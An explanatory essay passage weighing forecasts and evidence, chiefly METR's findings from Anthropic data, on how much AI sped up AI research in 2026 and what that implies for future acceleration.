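Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. METR's central figures imply that AI alone sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, because they thought diminishing returns and dependence on computing power would make one hard to achieve. At the low end of METR's range, however, Greenblatt's forecast would have been right. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

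Estimates of how much AI helped engineers were also low. *my picture of the present in ai* estimated that AI sped up research engineering 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An earlier forecast from Redwood Research was about twofold by early 2027. Even if a twofold gain applied to all research labour, overall progress would be only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast under the table's assumptions, which is roughly what Greenblatt expected. The forecasters may therefore have been right about how much a given gain in labour speeds up company-wide progress, but wrong about how soon AI would make researchers so much more productive.

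In an August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked a small group of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median specialist gave this a chance of about 20%, and the median superforecaster about 8%.

A doubling at one company would not count as such a tripling, but it came more than two years before the deadline. Someone who gave a tripling an 8% chance because they doubted even a small acceleration should now raise that estimate, but someone who expected an early gain from automating coding and then a long plateau could leave theirs nearly unchanged. The sample was small, so the two medians are better read as a record of what some informed people thought in 2025 than as an estimate of the true odds.

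In August and September of the same year, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected agents to develop gradually from assistants into independent AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

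The disagreement could reflect either knowledge or bias. Company researchers see how useful the newest models are, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress and profit from it. METR expected little acceleration until it saw Anthropic's data, which suggests that knowledge explains at least part of the disagreement. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. A year later, METR's evidence for a faster trend came largely from models that Anthropic had not released.

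The AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had considered extreme, forecast the early speed-up better than the cautious estimates did. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic reached a twofold speed-up several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. The later speed-ups it forecasts, of 25 and 250 times, depend on AI that can replace the best researchers and then surpass them. A twofold speed-up in 2026 is little evidence about whether AI will do either.

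### Acceleration so far and acceleration to come

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the published measurement only compares the slope before October 2025 with the slope after, so a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would fit that measurement about as well as one that was still rising.

If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, it would make as much progress in the two years after October 2025 as it used to make in four. If the pace doubled again in the second year, it would make six years' worth. METR saw some growth rates increasing further, which favours the second possibility, but outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is because of Anthropic's redactions.

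Cotra's argument also explains how the pace can stay constant while the feedback continues. Improvements get harder to find, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at twice its old speed. The pace keeps rising only if each new model adds enough to research productivity to outweigh this. Cunningham and colleagues put that threshold at about 15% per ECI point. The self-reported figures, which rose from 6 to 12 times within a few months, would easily meet it if they were accurate. Doubts about self-reports therefore affect the forecast much more than the measurement of progress so far.

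### Faster work on improvements within human reach

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important but likely to grow. McCandlish likewise summarised METR's view as that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The doubling therefore came mostly from people trying, building and measuring things faster. Nothing published suggests that it depended on ideas the best researchers could never have had. Even if AI proposed some of the improvements, people had to judge them promising and allocate experiment compute to them.

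These observations test the feedback loop in practice. They suggest that AI below the level of the best human researchers can already speed up the development of its successors, at least at one company and on tasks that are easy to check. They cannot show what an AI researcher better than any human would find, because no company had one to observe.

They do bear indirectly on the apple-picking model, in which the jump at human level is large only if people have already found nearly everything within their reach. Anthropic's software progress continued at about double the old pace for a year, and METR saw no sign of strongly diminishing returns. If people had already found nearly everything within their reach, a workforce several times as productive should have run out of improvements quickly. So there were probably still many improvements that people could find with AI's help. Some of these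 may have been beyond unaided researchers, since AI can extend people's reach as well as their speed, and the public evidence does not separate the two effects.
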